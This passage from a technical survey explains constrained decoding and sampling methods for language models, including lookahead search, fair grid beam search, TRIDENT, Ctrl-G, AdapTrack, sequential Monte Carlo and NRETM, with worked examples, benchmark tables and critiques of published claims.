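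Coverage falls below 100% partly because of NeuroLogic's design. The objective it approximates subtracts a penalty for each unmet clause, and at the end the program returns the best text among those that meet the most clauses, even if no text in the beam meets them all. The four clause states also don't account for length, so a clause counts as repairable even when too few tokens remain to repair it.

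Scoring may explain some of the rest. A search with one beam per state should return only texts that its automaton accepts, yet its coverage was 97.6%. The decoder may accept some word forms that the scoring program does not reduce to the expected dictionary form.

### Looking a few words ahead

NeuroLogic adds a bonus only once a required phrase has begun, so it does not reward earlier words that make the phrase more likely. For example, if "snow" must appear, "winter" is a better choice than "summer", even when "summer" is the more probable next word.

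The 2021 follow-up adds this foresight. It borrows from A\* search, a route-finding method that ranks a partial route by its cost so far plus an estimate of the cost still to come. For each candidate, the model continues the text for a few tokens, and the program finds the highest probability that any missing phrase reaches along the way. It adds the logarithm of that probability, times a weight λ₂, to the candidate's score:

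h = λ₂ × max log P(a begins at position t′)

where the maximum covers the missing phrases a and the positions t′ within the lookahead. Suppose "summer" has a probability of 0.3 and "winter" 0.2, but "snow" never gets above 0.001 after "summer" and reaches 0.05 after "winter". With λ₂ at 1, the comparison is 0.3 × 0.001 = 0.0003 against 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, and "winter" wins.

Lu and colleagues found that looking five to seven tokens ahead worked best on CommonGen. Longer lookaheads did worse, probably because the forecasts become less accurate. Continuing the text greedily was the fastest option and worked almost as well as exploring several continuations. Lookahead still needs extra model calls, so they tried only the greedy version on GPT-2 without fine-tuning.

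In that setting, the search raised the average human rating of the small model's text from 2.50 to 2.70, higher than any method achieved with the same model fine-tuned on the task.

CommonGen coverage barely rose for the fine-tuned model, from 97.7% to 97.8%. Coverage reached 100% on two other tasks, up from 97.6% for describing a table of facts and from 90.6% for writing a question around keywords such as Nevada, desert and border, although the formula for questions also required a question word at the start and an auxiliary verb soon after. With the same search, coverage stayed below 98% only on CommonGen, where inflections matter, which is further evidence that word forms cause part of the shortfall.

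### Giving rare words a fair chance

Grid beam search has a more specific weakness, which Papay and Klinger analysed and partly corrected in 2026. It compares partial texts that have met the same number of constraints, even if they have met different ones. Common words usually have higher probabilities than rare ones, so the search tends to keep texts that use the common words first. This leaves the rare words until the end, where they may fit badly.

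Their fair grid beam search keeps the same beams but changes the ranking inside each. It estimates what the remaining words will cost and subtracts this from the score:

score(h) = ln P(h) − C(q)

Here h is a partial text and q is the automaton state it has reached. C(q) is the lowest total weight of any path from q to an accepting state, where each token's weight is −ln of its average probability.

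Suppose a sentence must contain "dog", which has an average probability of 0.01, and "javelin", which has an average probability of 0.0001. One partial text contains "dog" and has a probability of 0.01, and another contains "javelin" and has a probability of 0.0002. Grid search scores the first fifty times higher. The fair version effectively multiplies each text's probability by the average probability of its missing word, which gives 0.000001 for the first and 0.000002 for the second. It therefore ranks the second higher, because that text already contains the less probable word.

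The averages come from next-token distributions the model produced during earlier searches with a similar prompt and constraints, so the first text has to be generated with ordinary grid search. Computing C for every state takes time that grows exponentially with the number of constraints but needs no model calls.

In the first experiment, TinyLlama wrote a sentence for each of 1,000 random sets of five words. The table shows the correlation between a word's frequency in English and its place among the required words in the sentence. A negative value means that common words tended to come first. The third column is the average −ln P of the finished texts, so lower is better.

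| Method | Correlation | Average −ln P | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| One beam per state | 0.018 | 58.40 | 46.6 |
| Grid beam search | −0.100 | 60.81 | 21.2 |
| Fair grid beam search | 0.027 | 60.48 | 22.0 |

Only the grid search correlation differs significantly from zero, so the correction removed the bias, but it did much less to improve the texts. Fair grid search lowered −ln P by 0.33, which makes a text about 1.4 times as probable, whereas one beam per state found texts about eleven times as probable as grid search did. Fair grid search therefore closed about a seventh of the gap in −ln P. For five single-token words, one beam per state took only about twice as long, although it was supposed to be impractical.

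The second experiment used Llama-3.1 8B on 400 CommonGen tasks and allowed all inflected forms. The correlation shrank from −0.28 to −0.06, and the average −ln P fell by more than 1, which makes a text at least 2.7 times as probable. Both methods took about 210 seconds per text, of which computing the costs took less than one second. The automata were too large for the researchers to run one beam per state.

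The prompt did not tell the model which words to use in either experiment. Leaving them out isolates the effect of the search, but most users would include them. When Papay and Klinger did so, the average probabilities of the required words changed and the fair version behaved erratically. They also collected no human ratings, and more probable text is not necessarily better.

### Steering by distance to acceptance

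None of these methods measures whether enough room remains to finish. The decoder that Collura and colleagues published in 2025, under the names TRIDENT and ABS, does, using the distance test described earlier. It also raises the scores of tokens that complete or begin a word leading towards acceptance, and raises them more as the limit approaches. The strength of this push is:

α = α_min + (1 − α_min) × min(1, (d / r)^γ)

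where d is the distance to acceptance, r is the number of tokens remaining, and α_min and γ are settings. With α_min at 0.5, γ at 1 and a distance of 2, α is 0.6 when ten tokens remain, 0.75 when four remain and 1 when two remain.

The program raises the log-probability of a helpful token a fraction α of the way towards that of the most probable token. If the helpful token is at −7 and the top token at −1, an α of 0.6 moves the helpful one to −3.4, which raises its probability from about 0.001 to 0.03. At an α of 1, the two are almost equal. When the search ends, the program ranks the remaining texts by their original probabilities, so the adjustment affects which texts remain but not the final choice among them.

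Collura and colleagues offer a proof that the text this search returns satisfies the formula if the starting distance is within the length limit. The proof shows that, after every step, each surviving text is no further from acceptance than the number of tokens left. This holds at the start by assumption. If it holds before a step, some next token brings the text closer, and the program discards any token that would leave it too far away. When no tokens remain, the distance must be zero, so the automaton accepts the text.

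The claim that some next token always brings the text closer is true if every required word is a single token. But in the algorithm as printed, the automaton moves only at the end of a word. In the earlier example, "politician" takes three tokens and the end marker takes one. Suppose "cat" has appeared and exactly four tokens remain. After the first token of "politician", three remain, but the distance is still four because the automaton has not moved. The program therefore blocks that token and every other one. An automaton that reads characters or tokens would avoid this, because its distance can fall within a word. The early push and a generous length limit make such dead ends unlikely, and every output in the published text-generation tests satisfied its constraints.

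The hardest of these tests was Ordered CommonGen, in which the concepts must appear in a given order. The formula uses the precedence reading, so each concept may appear only after the first mention of the one before it on the list. Collura and colleagues constrained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model but gave OpenAI's models only the instruction.

| System | Constraints met | BLEU-4 | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|
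| GPT-3.5 | 64.5% | 24.9 | 13.5 |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 23.7 | 12.4 |
| GPT-4o | 73.9% | 25.2 | 13.4 |
| o1 | 99.8% | 24.3 | 12.9 |
| Llama 8B with TRIDENT | 100% | 25.6 | 13.6 |

The small model matched much larger ones in quality while meeting every constraint. But o1, which reasons in writing before it answers, came within 0.2 points without intervention in its decoding. All four OpenAI models date from 2024 or earlier. The paper gives no result for Llama with the instruction alone, so the table does not show how much the search contributed.

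### A leap in one score only

TRIDENT's results are harder to interpret on the standard, unordered CommonGen. Its closest competitor there was Ctrl-G, from Zhang and colleagues, which guides generation with a second, simpler model. Both methods used GPT-2 without training on the task's concept sets, and both reached 100% coverage. TRIDENT was almost five times as fast as Ctrl-G with four beams and about 1.3 times as fast with 128.

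| Method | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | CIDEr | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ctrl-G | 32.1 | 45.2 | 16.0 | 30.8 |
| TRIDENT | 47.9 | 48.7 | 15.7 | 29.3 |

TRIDENT's BLEU-4 score is 50% higher, while its CIDEr and SPICE scores are slightly lower. The pattern is the same with the fine-tuned GPT-2, where TRIDENT scored 49.5 on BLEU-4 against 34.0 for the best earlier method, but 16.2 against 17.2 on CIDEr. (ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed.)

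The search could have caused part of this. A wide beam favours probable texts, which contain many stock phrases. BLEU-4 gives full credit for a stock phrase that also occurs in a reference sentence, whereas CIDEr gives little. But the two scores measure much the same overlaps with the references and usually move together. When NeuroLogic raised GPT-2's BLEU-4 by 2 points, CIDEr rose by 1.3. A gain of nearly 16 points in BLEU-4 with no gain in CIDEr would be very unusual.

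A difference in scoring seems more likely. Collura and colleagues took the competitors' CommonGen scores from earlier papers and computed only their own. BLEU scores can change with how a program splits words, treats capitals and combines sentences. On Ordered CommonGen, where there were no earlier scores to copy, TRIDENT's BLEU-4 was only 0.4 points above that of the next-best system. Running one scoring program on the saved outputs of both methods would show whether the scoring differed. If it did, the small gaps in CIDEr and SPICE are no more reliable than the large one in BLEU-4.

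## Sampling from the model's own distribution under a constraint

A search returns one text, and it returns the same one each time it runs on the same prompt. Someone who wants twenty different product descriptions needs random samples instead. Sampling with masking gives variety, but it returns some valid texts much too often, and others much too rarely, to match the model's own probabilities.

### The conditional distribution

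The conditional distribution gives each valid text its proper frequency. It keeps only the texts that satisfy the constraint Φ and rescales their probabilities:

P(y | Φ) = P(y) / P(Φ), for every text y that satisfies Φ

Conditioning divides the probability of each valid text, meaning each text that satisfies the constraint Φ, by P(Φ), the total probability of all valid texts. The divisor is the same for every valid text, so if one was three times as probable as another, it still is. According to *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025), conditioning is the only method that preserves all of these ratios.

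A program that generates one token at a time needs the same rule for the next token w:

P(w | text so far, Φ) ∝ P(w | text so far) × P(Φ | text so far, w)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the program multiplies the two factors for each token and then rescales the products to sum to 1. The first factor is the ordinary next-token distribution. The second is the chance that the finished text would satisfy the constraint if the model wrote w and then continued without the constraint. Masking treats this chance as 1 whenever it is above zero.

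Suppose a model writes two-token texts, starting with A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time. The second token is valid 1% of the time after A and 90% of the time after B.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of this opening | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Chance of a valid ending | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Product | 0.009 | 0.090 |
| Correct share of valid texts | 9% | 91% |
| Share under masking | 90% | 10% |

Masking allows both openings because both have valid endings. After A, the mask forces one of the rare valid endings without correcting for their rarity. Masking divides a text's probability by Z₁ × Z₂, the product of the rescaling factors from the masking loop. This product is 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B, so masking inflates the probability of texts that start with A 90 times as much as that of texts that start with B. If the model's output would nearly always satisfy the rule anyway, every Z is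 close to 1 and masking distorts the probabilities very little.

The AdapTrack paper by Li and colleagues uses a test that earlier researchers designed to expose this bias. The model has to write five random bits, and the constraint allows only 00000 and strings that start with 1. The 17 valid strings should be equally likely, so 00000 should come up about once in 17 attempts. Under masking it comes up about half the time, because the model starts with 0 about half the time and can then only finish with more zeros.

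### Why the exact calculation is hard

In real text, the chance of a valid ending is a sum over every possible continuation. As mentioned earlier, computing such a sum is in general at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. The proof in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* takes a CNF formula with m true-or-false variables and builds a model around it:

1. The model writes m digits, each 0 or 1 with probability ½. The digits give every variable a value.
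2. It checks whether these values make the formula true, which takes little time.
3. If they do, it ends the text. If they don't, it adds one of two filler tokens, each with probability ½, and then ends the text.

The constraint requires the text to end right after the m digits. Only solutions of the formula produce such a text, so the probability of satisfying the constraint is the number of solutions divided by 2ᵐ. For (a ∨ b) ∧ ¬c, three of the eight possible assignments are solutions, so the probability is 3/8. A fast way to compute this probability for every such model would also be a fast way to count the solutions of every formula, so computing it is #P-hard.

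The same model shows that finding the most probable text is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. With three variables, each solution gives one text with probability 1/8, while each non-solution gives two texts with probability 1/16 each, one for each filler. If the formula has a solution, the most probable text therefore contains one, so finding that text is enough to decide whether the formula has a solution.

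The constraint in this proof is only a fixed length, which a small automaton can check. The difficulty comes from the model, whose last decision depends on every digit it has generated. A fixed opening is easy for any model, because generation can start from it. Generating text with a fixed ending or filling a gap in the middle is hard in general.

These worst-case theorems show that no method is efficient for every possible model, but they don't establish that the task is hard for any particular trained model. Language models aren't trained to evaluate hidden formulas, and the probability that a trained model's output will satisfy the constraint may be much easier to estimate. The paper describes familiar near misses, such as a line of verse with one syllable too many, as consistent with its results, which is a weaker claim than saying the results explain them.

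### Markov chains are not hard

The hardness depends on the model having unlimited memory. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* states that bounded-state models, such as a Markov chain in which each word's probability depends only on the word before it, are tractable under any constraint that a finite automaton can check. The TRIDENT theorem of Collura and colleagues, mentioned earlier, contradicts this. It states that finding the most probable text is NP-hard even for a Markov chain whose only constraint fixes the word at one position.

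A short algorithm settles the question. Let best(t, w) be the probability of the most probable text of t words that ends in w:

best(1, w) = P(w)

best(t, w) = max over v of best(t − 1, v) × P(w | v)

To find the best ten-word text that ends in "ball", a program fills in this table up to position 10, looks up "ball", and traces the choices back. With a vocabulary of V words, each position takes V² multiplications. This method solves exactly the problem in the theorem, so the theorem is false unless every NP problem has a fast solution. The proof fails at the routing problem discussed earlier.

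Contrary to another argument by Collura and colleagues, the standard algorithm works on models with zero probabilities, because a zero is never chosen as the maximum. Replacing a language model with a simpler one makes constraints tractable, although their theorem was meant to show that it does not. Replacing "max" with a sum in the algorithm gives the total probability of all valid texts, and this also works when an automaton is added.

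### Ctrl-G

Ctrl-G, by Zhang and colleagues, estimates the chance of a valid ending with a hidden Markov model. Ctrl-G extends GeLaTo, a 2023 method that worked the same way but could only require keywords. A hidden Markov model has a fixed number of internal states. At each step, it moves to a new state at random and then emits a token, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. It generates poor text, but its chance of satisfying a constraint can be computed exactly.

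Ctrl-G has four steps:

1. **Distil.** Sample many texts from the language model and train a hidden Markov model to imitate them. One hidden Markov model serves every later constraint.
2. **Compile.** Turn the constraint into a deterministic automaton.
3. **Work backwards.** For every position t, hidden state z and automaton state s, compute G(t, z, s), the chance that the rest of the text will end in an accepting state.
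4. **Reweight.** During generation, multiply the language model's probability for each token by the hidden Markov model's estimate that the constraint will be met after it, then rescale and sample.

The third step starts at the maximum length n, where G is 1 if s is accepting and 0 otherwise. It then moves back one position at a time:

G(t, z, s) = Σ over z′ of P(z′ | z) × Σ over w of P(w | z′) × G(t + 1, z′, δ(s, w))

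Here z′ is the next hidden state, w is the next token, and δ(s, w) is the automaton state after reading w. In the fourth step, the program averages G over the hidden states, weighting each by its probability given the text so far.

Grouping tokens that lead to the same automaton state reduces the computation to O(nmh²), where n is the length limit, m is the number of transitions between automaton states, and h is the number of hidden states. Doubling n or m doubles the computation, and doubling h quadruples it.

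Every output satisfies the constraint, because the automaton determines which tokens have no valid continuation. The frequencies are only approximately right because they depend on how well the hidden Markov model imitates the language model. Even a rough estimate helps a lot. If the estimated chance of a valid ending were 2% after A and 80% after B, when the true chances are 1% and 90%, A would open 18% of the texts. The correct share is 9%, and masking gives 90%.

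Zhang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a sentence that must end with "in the park". Guidance, which only masks disallowed tokens, attached the phrase to an unrelated fragment ending in "heavily secured." Ctrl-G generated "A man and a woman are walking in the park".

Ctrl-G, which reached full coverage on CommonGen, also reached it on harder tasks with more than five concepts. It also did well at filling gaps in short stories, although its language model was not trained for this. With 13% of the text missing, it matched a model trained to fill gaps (BLEU-4 of 85.4 against 85.2). With 40% missing, it scored 57.2 against the trained model's 53.8.

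### A comparison with GPT-4

Zhang and colleagues also applied Ctrl-G to TULU2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, and compared the combination with GPT-4 as a writing assistant. The systems had to continue a story or insert a passage into it. Some tasks required one to three phrases, some set a range for the number of words, and some did both. Three people rated each passage from 1 to 5 without knowing the constraints. The last column gives the share of passages that met the constraints and scored above 3.

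| Task and system | Average quality | Constraints met | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation, GPT-4 | 4.40 | 57% | 56% |
| Continuation, Ctrl-G | 4.08 | 100% | 92% |
| Insertion, GPT-4 | 3.44 | 36% | 24% |
| Insertion, Ctrl-G | 3.67 | 100% | 79% |

Ctrl-G wrote better insertions than GPT-4 but worse continuations. It did better on insertions even though TULU2-7B was not given the text after the gap. That text was part of the constraint, so only the hidden Markov model steered the passage towards it.

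The comparison understates what GPT-4 could have done with a verifier. Each system generated 128 candidates per task, and the researchers kept the most probable one without first discarding the GPT-4 candidates that broke the constraints. GPT-4's chosen candidate complied in 57% of continuation tasks, so in many of the remaining tasks at least one of its other candidates probably complied.

Ctrl-G also takes more work to set up. For TULU2-7B, the researchers sampled 5 million texts and trained a hidden Markov model with about 2 billion parameters. Another language model would need its own hidden Markov model.

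### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling needs no second model. The program draws a complete text without any constraint, keeps it if a verifier accepts it, and otherwise starts again. The accepted texts follow the conditional distribution exactly, and the program never computes the intractable sums. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* concludes that exact sampling requires those sums, but this applies only to methods that reweight tokens from left to right.

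Getting a valid text takes 1 / P(Φ) attempts on average. In the example with A and B, P(Φ) is 0.099, so it takes about ten attempts. For a rule that the model satisfies once in a million texts, it would take about a million.

Park and colleagues introduced grammar-aligned decoding in 2024. *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling* (Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck, 2024) describes how the method samples repeatedly, using earlier samples to learn how much probability leads to invalid text. It starts by assuming that every allowed token will lead to valid text, then lowers its estimates of how likely this is as it learns more.

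In the example, the first sample probably starts with A. The program then finds that 99% of the probability after A is invalid and lowers its estimate for A from 1 to 0.01. For the next sample, A's weight is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and B's is still 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so A's share falls to 8%. Once the program has also updated its estimate for B based on what follows it, A's share is the correct 9%. The early samples remain biased, so the method suits someone who needs many texts under the same prompt and constraint.

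### Going back during generation

AdapTrack makes a similar correction within a single text. Whenever it finds that some continuations are invalid, it recalculates the probability of each earlier token. It keeps each token with probability p′ / p, where p is the token's old probability and p′ is its new one. Otherwise it goes back and picks a different token.

If AdapTrack has written A, it calculates that A's probability should have been 8% instead of 90%. It therefore keeps A only about 9% of the time and otherwise switches to B. Across all possible runs of the algorithm on this example, A's final share is 9%, as it should be.

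In the matrix example from the section on masking, the model had written "matrix_" when the mask blocked "rank". AdapTrack lowers the probability of "matrix" from 60.46% to 0.55%, so it almost always backtracks. The most likely replacement is "linalg.matrix_rank", the current name of the function the model had started to write.

Li and colleagues tested the method on functions that now have longer names in TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. They also used HumanEval, a set of general programming problems. The table shows how often a single answer from greedy decoding was correct.

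| Test and model | No constraint | Masking | AdapTrack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed functions, DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 6.0% | 11.0% | 50.6% |
| Renamed functions in real code, Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 21.7% | 35.6% | 49.3% |
| HumanEval, Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 65.4% | 64.2% | 69.2% |

The gains are largest where the model can produce a valid answer but assigns higher probability to an invalid one that begins differently. On HumanEval, masking did slightly worse than no constraint, and AdapTrack did better than both.

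Li and colleagues prove that every returned text is valid and that the texts explored during a run have the right relative probabilities. The theorem does not cover texts the run never reached. Going back takes extra model calls, and the method requires the full set of valid tokens at every point it visits. Their type checker was too slow to compute this set, so in the programming tests they checked only the most probable tokens.

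### Repairing a complete draft

Ahmed and colleagues' method, locally constrained resampling, starts from a complete draft that may violate the constraint. For each position, it computes how probable every token in the vocabulary would be if the rest of the draft stayed the same. It then treats the positions as independent, which gives a simple distribution over texts similar to the draft. The method can condition this distribution exactly on the constraint.

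The program draws valid texts from this distribution, but their frequencies are wrong because the distribution treats tokens as independent. To correct for this, the program weights each text by the ratio of its probability under the language model to its probability under the sampling procedure, and picks one at random in proportion to the weights. The chosen text always satisfies the constraint, but its distribution is correct only in the limit of many samples. The method also takes a lot of computation because it scores every text that differs from the draft in one token, which is about two million texts for a 20-token draft and a vocabulary of 100,000.

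Ahmed and colleagues gave Llama3-8B prompts that tend to produce toxic text and banned a list of offensive words. Without the ban, 38.3% of the prompts led to at least one toxic continuation. Masking the words reduced this to 32.4%, and locally constrained resampling reduced it to 28.0%, with no difference in fluency between the two. With masking, the model can still generate the lead-up to an insult and then finish it with another word. Conditioning on the ban also makes the lead-up less likely, because most texts that start that way would end in a banned word.

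On Sudoku puzzles with ten missing digits, the method solved every puzzle, while GPT-4o mini solved 45%. The perfect score is little evidence of the language model's ability, because a normal Sudoku has only one valid solution and a program that can return only valid grids has to return that one.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo corrects the frequencies while the texts are still being written. Loula and colleagues combined it with masking in 2025. As *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* explains, their method keeps k partial texts, called particles, and repeats three steps:

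1. Add a token to each particle, using the mask.
2. Give each particle a weight, which with masking is the total probability Z of the allowed tokens at that step.
3. Draw k new particles from the old ones in proportion to their weights, so that some particles get copied and others disappear.

If the example uses 100 particles, about 90 start with A and 10 with B. At the second token, each A particle gets a weight of 0.01 and each B particle gets 0.9. The total weights are 0.9 for A and 9 for B, so A's share after the third step is 0.9 / 9.9, or 9%.

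The distribution converges to the correct one as the number of particles grows, but with few particles it can be far off. With only five, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that none starts with B, and no weighting can then bring B back. Ahmed, Belem and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models*, add that a few particles often end up with nearly all the weight. The third step then fills the set with copies of them, so the set loses variety.

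Better suggestions for the next token reduce the number of particles needed. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* tested two improvements with Llama-3.1-8B on function calls in JSON. One is the mask described earlier, which accounts for the token limit. Every output was valid with this mask, whereas 4.6% were invalid with ordinary masking even with 16 particles. The mask slowed generation by a factor of 1.10, compared with 1.08 for ordinary masking.

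The other improvement adds guidance from a hidden Markov model, as in Ctrl-G. With it, four particles gave 70.5% correct calls, compared with 69.7% for ordinary masking with sixteen. But the guidance made generation about ten times as slow, so at the measured speeds the four guided particles took roughly twice the computing time of the sixteen masked ones. A smaller hidden Markov model slowed generation only about threefold and reached 71.5% with sixteen particles.

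The method also works with nondeterministic automata, which Ctrl-G cannot use and which can be much smaller than deterministic ones. For the SQL queries in the same paper, the nondeterministic character-level automaton had about 8,000 states, and the deterministic one had about 57,000.

### Letting one model write the sampler

Someone still has to write the program that extends and weights the particles for each new constraint. In *Self-Steering Language Models*, Grand, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2025) use GPT-4o as a "planner" that reads the request and writes a short program for it. Many copies of a "follower", the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B, then generate text under the program's control. If the program crashes, the planner gets the error message and tries again.

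If the request fixes a word at a certain position, such as "Glasgow", the program inserts the word and multiplies the particle's weight by the probability the follower assigned to it. After "The year begins", that probability is tiny, so the particle will probably be replaced by one where the word fits.

Grand and colleagues tested this on sentence tasks from COLLIE and on puzzles such as writing a poem or planning a trip under several rules. Another model, GPT-4o mini, rated the coherence of every output from 1 to 10, including outputs that broke the constraints.

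| System | Sentences valid | Sentence coherence | Puzzles valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B alone | 4% | 9.0 | 8% |
| GPT-4o alone | 24% | 9.1 | 25% |
| Llama-3.2-1B with GPT-4o's programs | 81% | 5.7 | 42% |
| o1 | 95% | 7.7 | 82% |

GPT-4o was much better at writing a program that enforces the rules than at following them itself, but the program's sentences were far less coherent. The o1 model did better on both rule-following and coherence just by reasoning before it answered.

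More particles bring the output closer to the distribution that the program defines, which may not be the one the user wants. On one task, the share of valid sentences fell when the number of particles rose above eight. The program compared particles after every word using a general prompt that did not mention the required words, so it rated particles containing those words as improbable and discarded them.

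### Diffusion language models

Diffusion language models generate text in a different order, which changes what can be computed exactly. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) describes models that start with a row of placeholders. At each step, they predict a token for every position at once, keep some of the predictions, and turn the other positions back into placeholders.

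Within a step, the model draws the token at each position independently, so the tokens can form an invalid combination even if each is acceptable on its own. For example, "1." and ".1" are both valid numbers, but taking the first character of ".1" and the second of "1." gives "..". Masking each position separately cannot prevent this.

Independence also makes an exact solution possible. Dang and Ermon use a backward recurrence like Ctrl-G's, but because the tokens do not depend on each other, it tracks only the automaton's state and needs no hidden Markov model to approximate the language model. If the automaton is deterministic, each step samples exactly from the model's prediction restricted to valid texts, and the finished text always satisfies the constraint.

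The distribution over finished texts is still approximate. A correct sampler would weight each early choice by the chance that the unconstrained model would produce a valid text after it, but computing that chance over all the remaining steps is intractable. Nondeterministic automata add an error within each step, because a text that the automaton can accept in two ways counts twice.

The recurrence normally processes positions one by one, which more than doubled the running time in a test on function calls. Dang and Ermon reorganised it as a tree that processes many positions in parallel, reducing the overhead to 4%.

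Constraints helped most when the model sampled at random. On one set of function calls in JSON, the constraint raised Dream-7B's accuracy from 63.9% to 71.5% with greedy decoding and from 22.3% to 69.0% with random sampling. Accuracy reached 100% on Countdown, a number puzzle, because the automaton checked the arithmetic and the target number and so accepted only correct answers. On maths word problems, the automaton checked only where symbolic expressions appeared. With greedy decoding, LLaDA-8B, the other diffusion model tested, scored 49.2% on these problems with the constraint and 49.6% without it.

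## Training models to keep track of constraints

Decoding methods steer a model's output without changing its parameters. A developer can instead train the model to follow constraints. The obvious way is to fine-tune it on texts that satisfy them, but in the 2020 tests mentioned earlier, ten times as many examples improved GPT-2's constraint satisfaction only modestly. Lu and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning is under-specified, since a model can make the example texts more probable by picking up their style without learning to cover the required words. On CommonGen, GPT-2 with NeuroLogic's search covered 96.0% of the concepts without training on the task, while the fine-tuned model with ordinary beam search covered 82.2%.

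Researchers have since tried two remedies. One gives the model a running report on each constraint, and the other changes what training rewards.

### A tracker for each predicate

Wang and colleagues took the first approach in 2021 with NRETM, short for Neural Rule-Execution Tracking Machine. They attached it to T5, which has an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. The input includes the formula, written out as text. It can combine six predicates:

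| Predicate | True when |
|---|---|
| Copy(a) | phrase a occurs |
| Order(a, b) | a occurs before b |
| InSen(a, i) | a occurs in sentence i |
| Len(i, n) | sentence i has n words |
| StopWordCount(i, n) | sentence i has n stop words (very common words such as "the") |
| TranslatedOnce(i) | the output translates source sentence i once |

Each predicate has a tracker, a short Python program that reads the text so far and returns a flag: 0 for unsatisfied, 1 for in progress and 2 for satisfied. For Order, 1 means the first phrase has appeared and the second has not. For InSen, 1 means the model is writing the right sentence but has not yet used the phrase. The Copy tracker never returns 1. The trackers for length and stop words also return the number of words still to come.

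In one of their examples, the output must contain "car" and "snow" and have nine tokens. The model writes "The woman cannot drive her car in the snow". These are the flags before some of the tokens:

| Next token | "car" | "snow" | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | 1, nine left |
| car | 0 | 0 | 1, four left |
| in | 2 | 0 | 1, three left |
| snow | 2 | 0 | 1, one left |
| end of text | 2 | 2 | 2 |

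A state matrix stores the flags, with a column for each step and a row for each token of the input. The flag for "car" is therefore in the row for "car" in the formula. A fourth flag, N, marks a predicate that doesn't concern the row's token. Just before "in", the row for "car" contains "2 N (1,3)". The 2 means that "car" has appeared, the N means that the requirement for "snow" belongs to another row, and the 3 means that three tokens remain.

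The decoder reads the matrix through attention, the mechanism that lets it draw on the input at every step. Attention normally compares a query vector q from the decoder with a key vector k for each input token, turns the results into weights, and takes a weighted average of the tokens' value vectors v. NRETM uses a small extra encoder to convert each cell of the matrix into two more vectors, mᵏ and mᵛ, and adds them to the keys and values:

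eᵢⱼ = qⱼ · (kᵢ + mᵏᵢⱼ) / √d

oⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢⱼ (vᵢ + mᵛᵢⱼ)

Here i is the input token, j is the step, d is the length of the vectors, and the weights aᵢⱼ are the scores eᵢⱼ rescaled to be positive and sum to 1 over the input. The word "snow" in the formula therefore affects the decoder differently before and after "snow" appears in the output.

During training, the trackers run on a finished text that satisfies the formula, and the model learns to predict that text given the trackers' flags. Next-token training can now teach the constraint, because "one left" is strong evidence that the sentence is about to end. The countdown prompt that helped GPT-4.1 hit exact lengths works in much the same way, except that the model has to do the counting itself.

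### Counting improves most

Wang and colleagues tested NRETM on five-sentence stories, taking the required phrases and lengths from human-written stories. They fine-tuned plain T5 on the same data with the same formulas in its input, so the two systems differed only in the tracker. The table gives the share of stories that satisfied the whole formula, first in the preprint and then in the published version.

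| Formula | T5, preprint | NRETM, preprint | T5, published | NRETM, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four phrases in a given order | 97.0% | 97.4% | 95.6% | 98.3% |
| Phrases in given sentences | 98.7% | 98.8% | 94.6% | 97.6% |
| Two phrases in given sentences of exact length | 18.5% | 84.5% | 15.0% | 78.8% |
| Two phrases in given sentences, a banned phrase, and a length or stop-word count for one sentence | 23.5% | 49.4% | 32.4% | 70.0% |
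| Two phrases in given sentences, with a length or stop-word count for each | 11.0% | 35.9% | 18.7% | 64.7% |

(The second row uses two phrases in the preprint and four in the published version.) Plain T5 already handled order and placement well, so the tracker improved these only a little. It greatly improved control of exact length, and similarity to the human stories barely changed. Even without the tracker, T5 often came close to the required length. In the preprint, allowing an error of one word raised T5's score on the third formula from 18.5% to 67.6%, and NRETM's from 84.5% to 97.0%.

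The last two formulas exposed a flaw in the first design. An OR needs only one of its options, and two-thirds of the training stories for these formulas satisfied just one. Many of these stories therefore ended with a flag still unsatisfied, which taught the model it could stop early. In the published version, the flags for all the options of an OR change to "satisfied" as soon as one option is satisfied. The scores rose to 70.0% and 64.7%, but T5's own scores also rose between versions, so the fix may not explain the whole gain.

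The tracker also helped with sentence positions that were absent from training. Wang and colleagues trained both models to place phrases only in sentences three, four and five, then tested them on sentences one and two. T5 used 95.7% of the phrases but put only 19.7% in the correct sentence, against 97.7% for NRETM. T5 has to interpret an unfamiliar "1" itself, whereas NRETM's tracker does this for the model, and the flag changes to 1 at the right moment whichever sentence the formula specifies. The test used a familiar predicate with new numbers, which is easier than handling a new predicate.

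NRETM's flags are inputs to the calculation of token probabilities, but no program blocks a token that breaks the rule or stops the text from ending early. The published paper puts the chance of leaving a constraint unmet at under 1%, but in its story results between 1.7% and 35.3% of outputs failed. Moving the flags from the decoder's attention to the encoder's output lowered the score on the third formula from 78.8% to 14.2%, slightly below plain T5.

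### Verifiers as rewards

NRETM needs a modified model and a tracker that runs during generation. The approach that developers now use more widely, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, leaves the model's structure alone. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a verifier scores each one, and training makes the better answers more probable. A common version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), measures each score r against the others in its group:

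advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. The verifier can be any program, including one that counts words, because the method does not need the derivative of the count with respect to the model's parameters.

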